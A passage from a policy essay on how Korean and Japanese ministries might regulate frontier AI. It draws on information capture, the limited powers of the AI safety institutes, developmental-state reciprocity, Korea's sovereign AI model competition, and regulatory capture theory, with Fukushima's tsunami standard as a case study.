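In Crawford and Sobel's theory, a long submission conveys no more than a short one but does no harm, because the theory leaves out the time officials spend reading it. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how participants can gain control of a regulator's decisions by supplying far more information than the decisions require. Wagner calls this information capture, and her main example is the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

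The law requires the agency to consider every comment it receives but does not require comments to be short or relevant. Companies with lawyers and technical staff can therefore send letters, memoranda, formal comments and petitions throughout the life of a rule. Public interest groups with less money cannot keep up and begin to drop out, so a company can win by exhausting its opponents without persuading anyone. Officials also lose the people most likely to point out which parts of the companies' material are wrong or irrelevant.

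Wagner argues that information capture can succeed even when officials are determined to resist it, and even when companies do not intend it.

Much of the contact between regulators and firms happens before the public sees a draft. The EPA had an average of 178 contacts with outsiders per rule before it proposed its standards for toxic air pollution, according to research summarised in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. This was more than twice the average number of comments it received after publishing a proposal. The pre-proposal period averaged a little under four years. Contacts with industry outnumbered those with public interest groups by 170 to 1 and those with state regulators by 10 to 1. The public comments on a Korean decree or a Japanese guideline might similarly not include most of what companies told officials.

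Wagner's argument is partly about American courts, whose decisions give agencies and companies reasons to pile up evidence. Ministries in Korea and Japan may face less of this pressure, but they are just as short of time. A developer's report on a single AI model can run to hundreds of pages, and a ministry with few engineers may spend weeks on it without noticing that an important test is missing.

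One of Wagner's remedies is to set rival companies against each other. The maker of a safer product could petition the EPA to regulate a competitor's more dangerous one. Both companies would argue the facts at a hearing, and the agency would decide. Wagner expects companies to exaggerate the dangers of their rivals' products, but each could respond at the hearing. She also suggests a period of six months to a year in which companies could argue for the strictest of several proposed rules to gain an advantage over competitors.

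An AI developer could use this procedure to show that a safeguard its rival calls unaffordable already works in its own products. This is useful because a ministry finds the cost of safeguards harder to check than anything else. But rivals help less when they all want the same lax rule, because they may profit more from staying silent about each other's weaknesses.

Firms may disagree more in Korea than in most countries, because a strict version of Article 32 might for now bind only Korean developers' foreign competitors. Each side will exaggerate in its own favor, but MSIT would learn more from hearing both than from hearing only one.

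Mandatory disclosure works better for training compute, test results and incidents. The format matters as much as the duty to disclose. If every developer has to fill in the same short table listing its total compute, the tests it ran, the scores and the known failures, officials can compare companies and see what is missing. Disclosure in formats that developers choose themselves may only give officials more documents to read.

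When a public body runs tests, the ministry relies less on what companies choose to tell it, and publishing the results lets other researchers challenge the conclusions. The test questions may have to stay secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass.

### What the safety institutes can find out

Whether a ministry can run such tests depends on its AI safety institute. In *Toward a Safer Global AI Ecosystem and Digital Citizenship*, a 2025 presentation, the Korean institute's director, Kim Myung-joo (김, 2025), quotes the article of the AI Basic Act that provides for the institute. Article 12 allows the science minister to operate it and gives it six tasks:

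1. define and analyse risks to AI safety;
2. study safety policy;
3. study criteria and methods for evaluation;
4. study safety technology and standards;
5. cooperate with other countries;
6. support the safety of AI systems under Article 32.

None of these tasks gives the institute the power to demand a model, inspect a company's records or delay a release. Its influence depends on companies' cooperation and on whether MSIT acts on its findings.

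In Kim's outline of an evaluation, the institute runs individual tests on a model or system, using experts, automated tools and test datasets. It combines the results in a safety report and recommends improvements to the company. It publishes some information for businesses, public bodies and citizens who use AI, and keeps the rest confidential. The outline provides for non-disclosure agreements, under which a company can share material it would otherwise withhold, but can also negotiate what the institute may tell others. Confidential results will reduce MSIT's uncertainty only if the agreement allows the institute to share them with the ministry.

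Kim also describes the organisation as an "AI Sherpa Institute" that guides companies towards safe AI and helps make the country more competitive. Companies may be more willing to open their systems to an institute that guides them than to one that inspects them, but the institute may then find it harder to publish results that embarrass them.

*Release of the Third AI Safety Forecast Report* (February 2026), from the Korean institute K-AISI, described leading companies' evaluations of their own systems as becoming de facto standards. It called for a shared safety baseline and for more organisations to be able to evaluate AI. The forecast drew on keywords in news coverage from November 2025 to January 2026, in which safety institutes were the main link between other topics. That finding reflects the institutes' prominence in the news and is weak evidence of how well they can test a model.

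Ten ministries and agencies and five public bodies jointly set up Japan's AI safety institute, according to Japan AISI's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The factsheet describes the institute as an organisation that supports the government's work on AI safety and is expected to become the national hub for information on the subject. Having so many founders gives the institute access to expertise across government, but it may also mean that none of them feels responsible for forcing a dispute with a developer.

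Britain's institute, the usual comparison, grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that they had begun before the models' release. Like the Korean and Japanese institutes, the British institute had no legal power to insist on this access, so its advantage over them lies in its resources, its expertise and developers' willingness to work with it.

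| | Korea | Japan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | November 2024 | February 2024 | November 2023 |
| Formal role | Research and support under the AI Basic Act | Support for the government's work on AI safety | Government research and testing |
| Power to demand a model | None | None | None |
| Access to models | By agreement, with non-disclosure terms | By agreement | By agreement, including before release |

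Staff and budgets are harder to compare, because Kim's presentation and the Japanese factsheet give neither. Bengio and colleagues list nine of the British institute's staff in the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report* alone, which is a small indication of the institute's size. Headcount would also be an incomplete measure, because ten people who can run a difficult test on an unreleased model will do more to reduce a ministry's uncertainty than fifty who write policy papers.

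Better measures would be how many models an institute tested before release, whether it had the same access as the developer's testers, and how often its results changed a rule or a release. By these measures, the Korean institute's most promising work is on cyberattacks. Kim presents an international project that uses hacking contests to assess how well AI systems can solve security problems and exploit weaknesses. MSIT could use results like these to set a threshold for hacking ability itself, but it would still depend largely on developers and their rivals to learn what the safeguards above that threshold would cost.

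## How developmental states made favoured firms perform

The safety institutes in Korea and Japan depend on developers' goodwill because they have nothing to withhold from a developer that refuses to cooperate. The ministries that industrialised both countries also knew less about steel, ships and cars than the firms they supervised. But they controlled loans, import licences and access to the home market, and could make firms earn these through results that officials could measure, an exchange Amsden calls reciprocity.

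### Cheap loans for exports in Korea

Korea's military government took over the commercial banks in 1961. Officials could then choose an industry, admit a few companies to it, keep foreign competitors out and lend the companies money at interest rates below inflation. In return they set targets, mostly for exports. Companies that met them received more loans and licences to enter new industries. If a company departed from the plan, tax inspectors might audit it and its bank might refuse to renew its loans. India and Turkey also subsidised industry, but *Asia's Next Giant* describes their subsidies as mostly "giveaways", with no performance required in return.

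One of Amsden's examples is Shinjin, Korea's largest carmaker in the late 1960s. Shinjin could not withstand the oil crisis of the 1970s and competition from Hyundai's Pony. The government, acting as Shinjin's banker, transferred the company's holdings to the Daewoo group. Because the factories kept running, officials could punish owners whose firms failed without losing the industry.

Support for carmakers did not always depend on exports. According to Cherif and colleagues, carmakers received cheap loans and direct subsidies in the 1970s while selling mainly at home, and their profit rates were 30 percent below the manufacturing average. In 1982 the government began requiring them to report export targets and rewarding or punishing them according to their export figures. Exports rose from about 20,000 cars that year to 546,000 in 1987, or from 12 to 56 percent of production.

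The targets do not fully explain Hyundai's success. In 1981 Japan agreed, under American pressure, to limit its car exports to the United States. Japanese firms moved to more expensive models, which left the cheaper end of the market open to Hyundai. Korean officials also excluded firms for reasons other than poor performance. They forced Kia out of passenger cars in 1981 because they thought the market was too small for three makers, and gave it a monopoly in trucks instead. In 1989 they blocked a joint venture between Samsung and Chrysler, but let Samsung into the industry five years later.

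### Industry councils in Japan

MITI often agreed its targets with the firms that would have to meet them. In 1964 it set up a petrochemicals discussion group in which officials, company executives and outside experts planned new investment. The group decided in 1965 that any new plant for ethylene, the raw material of many plastics, should produce at least 100,000 tonnes a year, and in 1967 it raised the minimum to 300,000 tonnes. MITI could enforce the minimum without legislation because companies needed official approval to import foreign technology.

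Officials expected few companies to be able to build a 300,000-tonne plant. Many more did, often by finding partners to share the output, and the industry ended up with too much capacity. The firms had complied with the standard, but it did not restrain investment as intended. Their executives were well placed to know how many of them could build plants that large, and each company had an interest in building before its rivals did.

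MITI's power over a firm often came from controls unrelated to the dispute. Johnson's *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* describes how Sumitomo Metal Industries refused in 1965 to accept its share of a cut in steel production that the ministry had arranged. Sumitomo gave way after MITI threatened to restrict its imports of coking coal, which it needed to make steel. MITI's guidance on production was formally voluntary, as METI's AI guidelines are now, but METI has no comparable hold over an AI developer that ignores its guidelines.

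### Firms from a public laboratory in Taiwan

Taiwan's government created many of the firms itself, so it could get results without disciplining a large private firm. The Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) licensed chip-making technology from the American company RCA in 1976, trained engineers and ran a pilot plant. It then moved people and technology into new companies, including UMC in 1980 and TSMC, now the world's leading contract chipmaker, in 1987. According to Cherif and colleagues, ITRI and its electronics laboratory created 18 firms in the 1980s.

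ITRI's budget came through the executive and did not need the legislature's approval, which made it harder for politicians to steer research towards their supporters. The new companies had to find their own customers abroad. ITRI's staff had made chips themselves and kept in close touch with former colleagues in the companies, so they had much better information than a ministry that relied on formal submissions.

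UMC and TSMC both began as ITRI spin-offs, but in the 1990s they lobbied against further spin-offs. ITRI ended the programme, although it still had its engineers. A public laboratory can therefore reduce a state's information disadvantage, but it does not make the state immune to pressure from successful companies.

### Three views of firms as authors

Reciprocity, embedded autonomy and governed interdependence all describe close cooperation between the state and business, but they differ on what makes it safe for a firm to help write the rules.

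In *Asia's Next Giant*, Amsden argues that the state supported business while assuming that the interests of business "do not necessarily overlap" with those of society. Her argument implies that who writes a plan matters less than the conditions attached to state support. A firm can help draft the plan if the state measures the results and can withdraw its support. If support continues regardless of results, even a strict plan written entirely by officials will have little effect.

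Evans put more weight on the officials. He argued that autonomy comes from a bureaucracy with merit-based recruitment, long careers and a shared sense of purpose, and that embeddedness comes from regular channels through which officials and firms negotiate goals and revise policies. Officials make uninformed rules if they lack these channels, and end up serving the firms if they have the channels but lack cohesion. A co-drafted rule should therefore be good where a ministry has experienced staff who can reject a clause, and poor where the same firm deals with officials who change posts every year.

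Korea's Economic Planning Board, which set the direction for the car industry in the 1980s, had several of the features Evans looked for. It recruited from the country's best university, promoted by seniority and did not have to ask the legislature for its budget. It also heard from both parts makers, who asked for rules forcing carmakers to buy Korean components, and carmakers, who wanted to buy the cheapest parts anywhere. The parts makers were better organised, but Cherif and colleagues found that the board's centralised decision-making shielded it from their lobbying.

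Evans also expected success to weaken the arrangement, because firms need the state less and can resist it more as they grow. An industrial ministry may therefore lose influence over a firm by helping it succeed. UMC and TSMC's campaign against ITRI's spin-offs fits that expectation well.

Linda Weiss was more optimistic about strong firms. In *The Myth of the Powerless State* (1998), she described governed interdependence, a relationship in which the state and industry keep their independence and negotiate policy, but the state sets the broad goals and monitors the results. Either side may initiate a policy. An industry association may even design and run a programme, which Weiss did not regard as a surrender by the state. She thought well-organised firms made a government more able to act, because they could carry out what they agreed to.

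On Weiss's view, a framework drafted by Naver could be an acceptable regulatory template if MSIT had set the goal beforehand and checked the results afterwards. Evans would also ask whether anyone at MSIT could recognise a bad clause. Both would worry about the current suspension of MSIT's investigations under the AI Basic Act, because it removes the monitoring that distinguishes cooperation from deference.

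### Doubts about the state's control

David Kang argued in *Crony Capitalism* (2002) that Korea's officials were much less independent than this literature suggests. Politicians gave companies cheap credit and received money from them. A small number of politicians and business leaders held each other hostage, which kept corruption from ruining the economy. The government could destroy a conglomerate by cutting off its loans, but a large conglomerate's collapse would also have damaged the government. This limited how much money either side could take from the relationship.

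The transfer of Shinjin's holdings to Daewoo may have rewarded Daewoo's personal connections as well as punished Shinjin's failure. Cherif and colleagues mention that the father of Daewoo's founder had taught President Park Chung-hee, and they think the connection probably helped Daewoo win official support. From 1962 the state also guaranteed companies' foreign loans, and lenders expected it to rescue a favoured borrower with fresh credit. Firms therefore had reason to grow too large to fail, which made the state's threat to withdraw support less believable.

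If Kang is right, officials cannot rely on professional pride to keep a co-drafted rule from favouring the firm. The rule will reflect the balance of power between officials and the firm, and will become laxer when the firm gains power, even if the drafting procedure stays the same.

In *Divided Sun* (1995), Scott Callon found a different weakness in four large computing projects that Japan's MITI promoted between 1975 and 1993. Rival companies were reluctant to share their best research, and MITI fought with other parts of the government over control. The Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort begun in 1982 to build computers for artificial intelligence, had little commercial success. Callon argued that MITI's methods suited a country catching up with known technology, but worked much less well once Japan had reached the frontier and nobody knew which target was right. Officials face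 a similar problem with AI safety because there is no proven foreign method they can copy for making the most capable models safe.

Some economists doubt that the state led growth at all. Richard Beason and David Weinstein compared Japanese industries from 1955 to 1990 in *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan* (1996). They found that slow-growing industries received a disproportionate share of subsidies, protection and cheap loans, and found no sign that this support raised productivity. The evidence for Korea is more favourable. Nathan Lane's *Manufacturing Revolutions* (2025) found that industries targeted in the government's 1970s heavy-industry drive grew more than others. It also found that the benefits lasted after the drive ended and extended to industries that bought the targeted industries' products.

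These studies measure the effects of support but do not isolate the effect of threatening to withdraw it, which is the part of reciprocity a safety regulator would want to copy.

### How the old tools weakened

By the 1990s the governments of all three countries had given up many of the tools they had used to influence firms. Japan had removed most controls on foreign exchange and technology imports decades earlier. Korean conglomerates had acquired finance companies and could borrow abroad, so officials' influence over the banks mattered less. Korea abolished its Economic Planning Board in a merger of ministries in 1994. From 1995, World Trade Organization rules prohibited most subsidies that depended on exports, which had been central to the bargain between governments and favoured firms.

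Korea's banks had spent years lending on government instructions and had little experience of judging borrowers. As the government relaxed its control, nobody else restrained the conglomerates, and many had borrowed far too much by the 1997 financial crisis.

Democracy had mixed effects on the state's ability to discipline firms. Authoritarian governments could punish firms quickly, but they could also choose to spare their friends. After 1987 Korean politicians needed money for competitive elections, and Kang argued that this strengthened the companies that could supply it. Leaders in Korea and Taiwan also found it harder to suppress opposition to their industrial plans. But Korean governments dealt with failing conglomerates more rationally between 1989 and 1998 than between 1984 and 1988, and they reformed the banks to reduce political influence over lending.

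In 2019 the *Review of International Political Economy* published an exchange on how much of the developmental state remained. Natasha Hamilton-Hart and Henry Yeung argued that global production networks, large private firms and democratisation had put pressure on its institutions in East Asia. A reply on Korea and Taiwan accepted this but noted that new bodies had taken over consultation and coordination, and that officials still held money and regulatory powers. It also stressed that the two countries had diverged, with Korea home to leading global brands and Taiwan to contract manufacturers.

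The exchange did not settle whether these bodies could still refuse a powerful firm. They need that ability to discipline firms, though not to coordinate them. Samsung Electronics accounted for 28 percent of Korea's research and development spending in 2016, more than the whole public sector. A ministry can arrange a meeting with such a company much more easily than it can check the company's claims.

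### Why safety is harder to reward

Exports were a useful measure of performance because foreign buyers had no part in the arrangement between the state and the firm. A Korean carmaker could lobby its ministry but had no such influence over what American families thought of its cars. Firms sometimes inflated their export figures, for example by selling abroad at a loss and recovering the money from customers in the protected home market, but officials could still check how many cars were shipped by counting them at the port.

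In a safety framework, the developer usually chooses the test, the passing score and the date. If a ministry rewarded developers for meeting their own thresholds, it would be like rewarding a carmaker for meeting a sales target that the carmaker had set and could lower, based on the carmaker's own count of sales. The closest safety equivalents to an export order are results on tests that the developer has not seen and did not design, and incidents recorded by people outside the company.

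Officials disciplined firms to promote growth rather than safety. The American Prospect's *East Asia's Challenge* (1990) points out that all successful developmental states disciplined labour, but Japan, Korea and Taiwan stood out because they disciplined business too. Workers, who faced many of the dangers in the new factories, had little say in the bargain between officials and firms.

Minamata, a town in southern Japan, shows how badly the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) could fail to regulate the industries it promoted. The chemical company Chisso discharged methylmercury into the bay there while making acetaldehyde, which is used in plastics and other products. Doctors reported the first cases of poisoning in 1956, and researchers at Kumamoto University identified organic mercury as the likely cause in 1959. The government accepted that explanation only in September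 1968, four months after Chisso had stopped using the process. In 2004 Japan's Supreme Court held the state liable for the harm after 1959 because MITI had not used its legal power to restrict the discharge.

In this case MITI had reliable evidence and the legal means to act on it, but acting would have hurt an industry it was trying to build. In 1970 parliament passed fourteen pollution laws, and the next year the government created a separate Environment Agency, which had no industry to promote.

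Developmental states sometimes put safety first. According to Cherif and colleagues, Korea's government trusted its manufacturers so little that, as late as the 1970s, it forbade them to make car components that affected safety. It handled safety through this ban and used targets and rewards only for sales.

### Korea's sovereign AI model competition

Korea now has a programme that closely resembles the old bargain. In June 2025, MSIT launched a competition to develop a national AI foundation model, a large model that companies can adapt for many uses. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the aim was to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. In August 2025, the ministry chose five groups, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The Asia Business Daily's *High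 Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* describes a plan to eliminate one group every six months.

The groups were to share support worth 200 billion won, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). It included training data and graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. But the government excluded SK Telecom and Naver Cloud from the first year's GPU support because they were also leasing GPUs to the programme, according to Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*. If eliminated, these two companies would therefore lose less computing power than a start-up would.

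In January 2026 MSIT eliminated two groups instead of the planned one. NC AI had the lowest total score. Naver Cloud was among the top four, but its model failed a separate test of independence. Companies could use open-source designs but had to train their model's weights from scratch, according to Digital Today.

MSIT thus removed Naver, the only Korean developer in METR's count of published safety frameworks, for a reason unrelated to safety. The removal is still good evidence of the ministry's autonomy. The five groups had discussed the criteria with officials in several rounds, so Naver had helped shape the criteria it then failed to meet. Weiss's theory allows for this, because a firm can help write a rule without controlling the result.

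The ministry then weakened its own decision by opening a further place to new applicants and to the two groups it had just eliminated. The start-up Motif Technologies won the place, only to lose it in the second round in August 2026. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gives the full results:

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
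|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International benchmark | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| Tests by a Korean public agency | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

The international benchmark, run by Artificial Analysis, is the competition's closest equivalent to an export figure, because neither the ministry nor the companies control it. Motif came first on it by a clear margin. LG came last and would have been eliminated if the benchmark alone had decided the result. Opinion counted for 60 of the 100 points, which let the ministry consider practical usefulness but made the outcome harder to verify.

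Motif objected to its elimination and wanted to know how the experts had reached their scores and whether the users had known which company made each model (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). If the users had known, a famous name could have helped LG or SK Telecom. MSIT replied that it had agreed the criteria with the participating companies and published them in advance. It had first withheld the companies' scores, then released the highest in each category (Money Today, 2026, *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models*). MSIT published the full results after Motif asked for them and the other companies agreed, but the elimination stood.

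### How much safety counts

Safety counts for very little in the competition. In the first round, the National Information Society Agency (NIA) tested reliability and safety with Korea's AI safety institute, along with mathematics, knowledge and the understanding of long texts. Together, these tests were worth 10 points out of 100. In the second round, the agency's tests were worth 15. Kim lists eight test areas, including "safety" and "social safety", while Money Today counts seven, only one of them for safety.

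If all the areas had equal weight, safety would account for 3.75 points under Kim's list and about 2.1 under Money Today's. The real figure is uncertain because the agency evidently did not weight the areas equally, as Upstage had more raw points than SK Telecom but a lower converted score. If 3.75 points is roughly right, SK Telecom or Upstage could have scored zero for safety and still finished ahead of Motif.

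The reported criteria also include no minimum score for safety. A company had to meet the independence condition whatever its other scores, and that condition was strict enough to eliminate Naver. Safety only added points, so a company could make up for a poor safety result with a model that wrote better Korean or pleased the user panels. A small rule change that made safety a condition too would have a large effect.

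The competition also gives MSIT a stronger threat than the AI Basic Act does. Ahn Se-jun's *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026) puts the GPU support for the third round at about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) per company over six months. That is more than 1,300 times the Act's maximum fine. MSIT could withdraw this support without proving a violation of the law, if it had announced the conditions beforehand.

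The ministry has since become less sure of its design. In August the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, questioned whether an evaluation system devised a year and a half earlier still made sense. In September he wrote that the government should think less about whom to eliminate and more about developing promising companies. Seo Hyo-bin's *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용* (서, 2026) reports that officials will set a "moving target" for the third round together with the three remaining companies. The official who announced this spoke of recent advances in AI agents, difficult reasoning and coding, but did not mention safety.

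Revising the target makes sense for a technology that changes every few months. But each revision gives the companies a chance to renegotiate how they are measured, which Korean carmakers could not do with foreign buyers. MSIT could reduce this risk by letting companies comment on the performance tests while having the safety institute alone choose the safety tests and keep the questions secret.

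MSIT expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 and has announced a larger programme to begin the following month. The state will invest 4.7 trillion won in it, including 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, and companies must match the investment (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports doubts about whether the two programmes can coexist, since users may prefer the more capable model.

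The new programme gives MSIT a chance to attach safety conditions before any money is paid. In early October the ministry had not yet decided who could take part or how it would choose among them. Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister, said in an interview in Ahn's *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026) that the finalists of the current competition might receive some advantage, because they had invested expecting continued support. Such an advantage would be fair to the companies, but it would also make support harder to withdraw.

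The programme could also produce the first Korean model covered by Article 32. To reach 10^26 operations in 100 days, each of the 10,000 GPUs would have to average about 1.2 × 10^15 operations per second, which is well within the capacity of such chips. MSIT would then have to decide whether the model also met the other two tests, and enforce the safety duties if it did. The state plans to invest by buying equity, so delaying the model's release could reduce the value of the government's shares.

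## Regulatory capture: how it works and how to detect it

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry acts to steer regulation towards its own interests and away from the public interest. If the Korean state buys shares in an AI developer, it will have a reason to enforce safety rules gently even if the developer never asks, but that is a conflict of interest rather than capture. Capture is hard to prove because a lenient rule looks much the same whether a company lobbied for it, officials believed in it or nobody knew enough to write a better one.

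### Stigler's claim and a stricter test

The economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) is the best-known account of regulatory capture, although it never uses that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Industries want four things from the state: money, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products and control of prices. Money is often the least attractive, because newcomers can claim a share of it.

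Stigler's main evidence was state weight limits on trucks, which were taking freight from American railways in the early 1930s. He predicted that states would allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so competed less with trucks. For four-wheeled trucks, all three predictions held across the 48 states, and the three factors together explained about half the variation in weight limits. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and could therefore compete with the railway.

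The national pattern fits lobbying by farmers and railways, but it does not show who persuaded the legislators, and one of the three factors, road quality, was also a matter of public interest. The Texas and Louisiana limits are better evidence, because protecting roads would not explain them.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that Stigler and many of his followers inferred a rule's purpose from its effects. Almost every rule benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them. They also criticise the use of an 1892 letter in which the railway lawyer Richard Olney predicted that America's new railway regulator would come to share the railways' view. The letter shows only what one interested observer expected, but scholars have often quoted it as proof of capture.

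Their own test has three parts. Anyone who alleges capture should:

1. define the public interest in a way that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers infer the public interest from statutes that a legislature has passed and courts have upheld. This keeps them from defining it by their own preferences, but it works poorly if the industry influenced the statute too.

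If a ministry adopted a company's safety framework because it had nothing better, the company's authorship alone would not meet the test for capture. The case would be strong if the company had campaigned against a stricter ministry draft and the ministry had then replaced that draft with the company's weaker text.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two degrees of capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the state abolished the regulation or replaced both the policy and the agency. Because they expect weak capture to be common, they reject the idea that finding capture is usually a reason to deregulate.

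Researchers who require proof of intent may miss real cases of capture. That risk is reasonable in scholarship, but a legislature need not wait for such proof before requiring officials to disclose their shares or meetings.

### Money, shared outlook and expertise

Material capture works through an official's own interests, such as a future job, shares or political donations. Officials can also be captured without personal gain, through a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. ProMarket lists his three mechanisms: officials favour the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people in their social circle. Kwak developed the idea in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, which is about American financial regulation.

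Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, says that cultural capture is hard to tell apart from ordinary ideology. An official may favour light regulation after years of socialising with bankers, or may have believed in it since university. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the first case would count as capture only if the banks had deliberately cultivated the official and changed a policy as a result.

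An official may also rely on a company simply because it knows more. As the economic analysis of delegation showed, this can serve the public well if the company's interests are close enough to the public's. Independent evidence helps distinguish honest reliance from capture, because an official who relied on a company only for its knowledge should be willing to change their mind when a better source contradicts the company.

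| | Why officials favour the firm's view | Evidence to look for | Useful safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material capture | They expect jobs, money or other gains | A benefit or promise linked to a favourable decision | Disclosure, recusal and limits on later jobs |
| Shared outlook | They identify with people in the industry or admire them | Officials dismiss outsiders' evidence but accept similar evidence from the industry | Officials with varied backgrounds and formal roles for critics |
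| Honest reliance | They know less than the firm | Officials change course when independent evidence contradicts the firm | Public laboratories and independent tests |

### The tsunami standard at Fukushima

Japan's standard for protecting nuclear plants from tsunamis is the best-documented case in the region of a regulator relying on a text that the regulated industry helped write. In 1966, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) received permission to build its Fukushima Daiichi plant based on a highest expected tsunami of 3.1 metres. It built the first four reactors on ground 10 metres above sea level.

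In 1999 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers set up a subcommittee on tsunamis, which published a tsunami assessment method for nuclear plants in February 2002. According to the later parliamentary inquiry, 17 of the subcommittee's 30 members and secretaries came from the industry, with 13 working for electricity companies, three for the industry's research institute and one for a power company's subsidiary. The chair, however, was a university tsunami specialist. The electricity companies paid the full cost of the work, about 184 million yen for research and 13.5 million for the society's review.

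The method starts from earthquakes known to have caused tsunamis. Engineers vary the position, angle and depth of each fault in a computer model and take the highest resulting wave. The subcommittee set the safety factor at 1.0, which added no margin to that figure. It also assumed no large tsunami source in the deep trench directly off Fukushima, where there was no historical record of one.

The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to METI, the ministry that promoted nuclear power. When TEPCO used the new method to raise its estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002, NISA accepted the result. NISA had no comparable method of its own, so at that point it could have been relying honestly on outside expertise.

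Within months, in July 2002, independent evidence came from the government's earthquake research headquarters, which said that a large tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima, and put the chance at about 20 percent in 30 years. In August, NISA officials asked TEPCO to calculate what such an earthquake would do. TEPCO staff resisted for about 40 minutes until the officials gave way, according to an internal company email that came to light in later litigation.

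In 2008, TEPCO calculated a tsunami height of 15.7 metres. Its managers decided not to build new defences straight away and instead asked the civil engineering society, whose own method had given the lower figure, to study the question. TEPCO told NISA about the 15.7 metres on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

| Year | Basis of the figure | Height above sea level |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tsunami from the 1960 Chilean earthquake | 3.1 m |
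| 2002 | Civil engineering society's method | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | TEPCO's trial calculation using the government's earthquake forecast | 15.7 m |
| 2009 | Civil engineering society's method with newer data | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | Flood level observed around reactors 1 to 4 | 11.5–15.5 m |

The flood at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011 disabled its backup power, and three reactors melted down. In July 2012 the parliamentary inquiry, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "profoundly manmade". It found that the regulators had become captive to the companies they regulated, which used their greater knowledge to delay or soften rules.

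Besides the tsunami subcommittee, the inquiry cited a working group of the Nuclear Safety Commission, a second regulatory body. In 1992 the group asked TEPCO and another power company to write a justification for not planning for long power cuts, and its report the next year largely followed TEPCO's answer. This is an especially bad form of co-drafting, because the officials had already chosen the conclusion and asked the companies only to justify it.

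There is some evidence for all three parts of Carpenter and Moss's test in the Japanese case. Japan's reactor law defined the public interest as preventing disasters, regulators kept weak requirements after receiving contrary evidence, and the companies deliberately resisted stricter ones. The evidence of capture is weaker for the 2002 method than for what happened afterwards. The industry held a majority of seats on the subcommittee and so had the opportunity to shape the method, but this does not show that the academics alone would have written a stricter one.

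The method's defenders note that it typically produced heights about twice those of the largest recorded tsunamis. The government's forecast was also uncertain, and the headquarters itself later gave parts of it a low reliability grade. Few seismologists expected an earthquake of magnitude 9, which was much larger than the one assumed in TEPCO's 15.7-metre calculation.

Courts have disagreed about whether stricter regulation would have prevented the Fukushima accident. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable. The majority reasoned that a sea wall designed for the calculated wave would probably not have stopped the real one, which was larger and came from a different direction. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that the government could also have required watertight buildings. In 2025 the court finalized the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives.

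Events at the Tokai plant, further south, suggest that an independent estimate could make a plant safer. In 2007 Ibaraki Prefecture published its own tsunami forecast, and the plant's operator raised a protective wall to 6.1 metres in response. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there. Water entered through an unfinished section and disabled one cooling pump, but the others kept working and the reactor shut down safely.

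Parliament replaced both regulatory bodies in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. It is attached to the environment ministry, but its five commissioners decide independently. Its staff generally cannot move back to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2014 it absorbed a public technical organisation with several hundred employees, which gave it more in-house expertise. The new law also lets it apply stricter standards to existing reactors.

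### Retired officials in industry

Amakudari, or "descent from heaven", is the Japanese practice of retired officials taking jobs in companies or bodies that their ministry supervised. After the Fukushima accident, METI counted 68 former officials who had taken posts at 12 power companies over 50 years. One was Toru Ishida, a former head of METI's energy agency, who became an adviser to TEPCO in January 2011, months after retiring, and resigned that April.

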